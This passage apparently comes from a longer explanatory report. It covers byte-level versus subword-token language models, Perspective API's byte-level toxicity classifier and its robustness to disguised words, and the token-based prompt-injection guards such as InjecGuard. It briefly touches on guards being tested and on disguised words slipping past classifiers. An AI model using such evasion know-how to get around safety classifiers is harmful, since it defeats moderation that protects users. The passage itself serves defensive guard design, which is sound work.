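Minixhofer and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that all leading language models still relied on subword tokens, and there is no public sign that any has switched since. The largest conversion to bytes, of Qwen3.8-27B, is a research project whose developers have not released the weights.

At least one widely used guard model read bytes. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a classifier for toxic comments that Google put into its public moderation service. At each position, the classifier scores blocks of one to four bytes and blends them according to their scores, so it doesn't depend on a single way of splitting the text. With 102 million parameters, it had an average score of 0.910 across 12 languages, compared with 0.840 for a token-based classifier more than twice its size, though it did slightly worse in English.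 It also matched or beat the token-based models on comments with disguised words.

Google may have changed the model since, and Perspective API's last day will be 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Guards against prompt injection still commonly use token-based models. *JavelinGuard* (2025) says that one of them, InjecGuard, is based on DeBERTa, and several of the guards that Hackett and colleagues tested also belong to the DeBERTa family.

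Guard models may still be the best place to start replacing tokens with bytes. They are small, so a sequence four times as long adds much less computation than it would in a large model, and misspelled or disguised words are a large part of what they have to catch.
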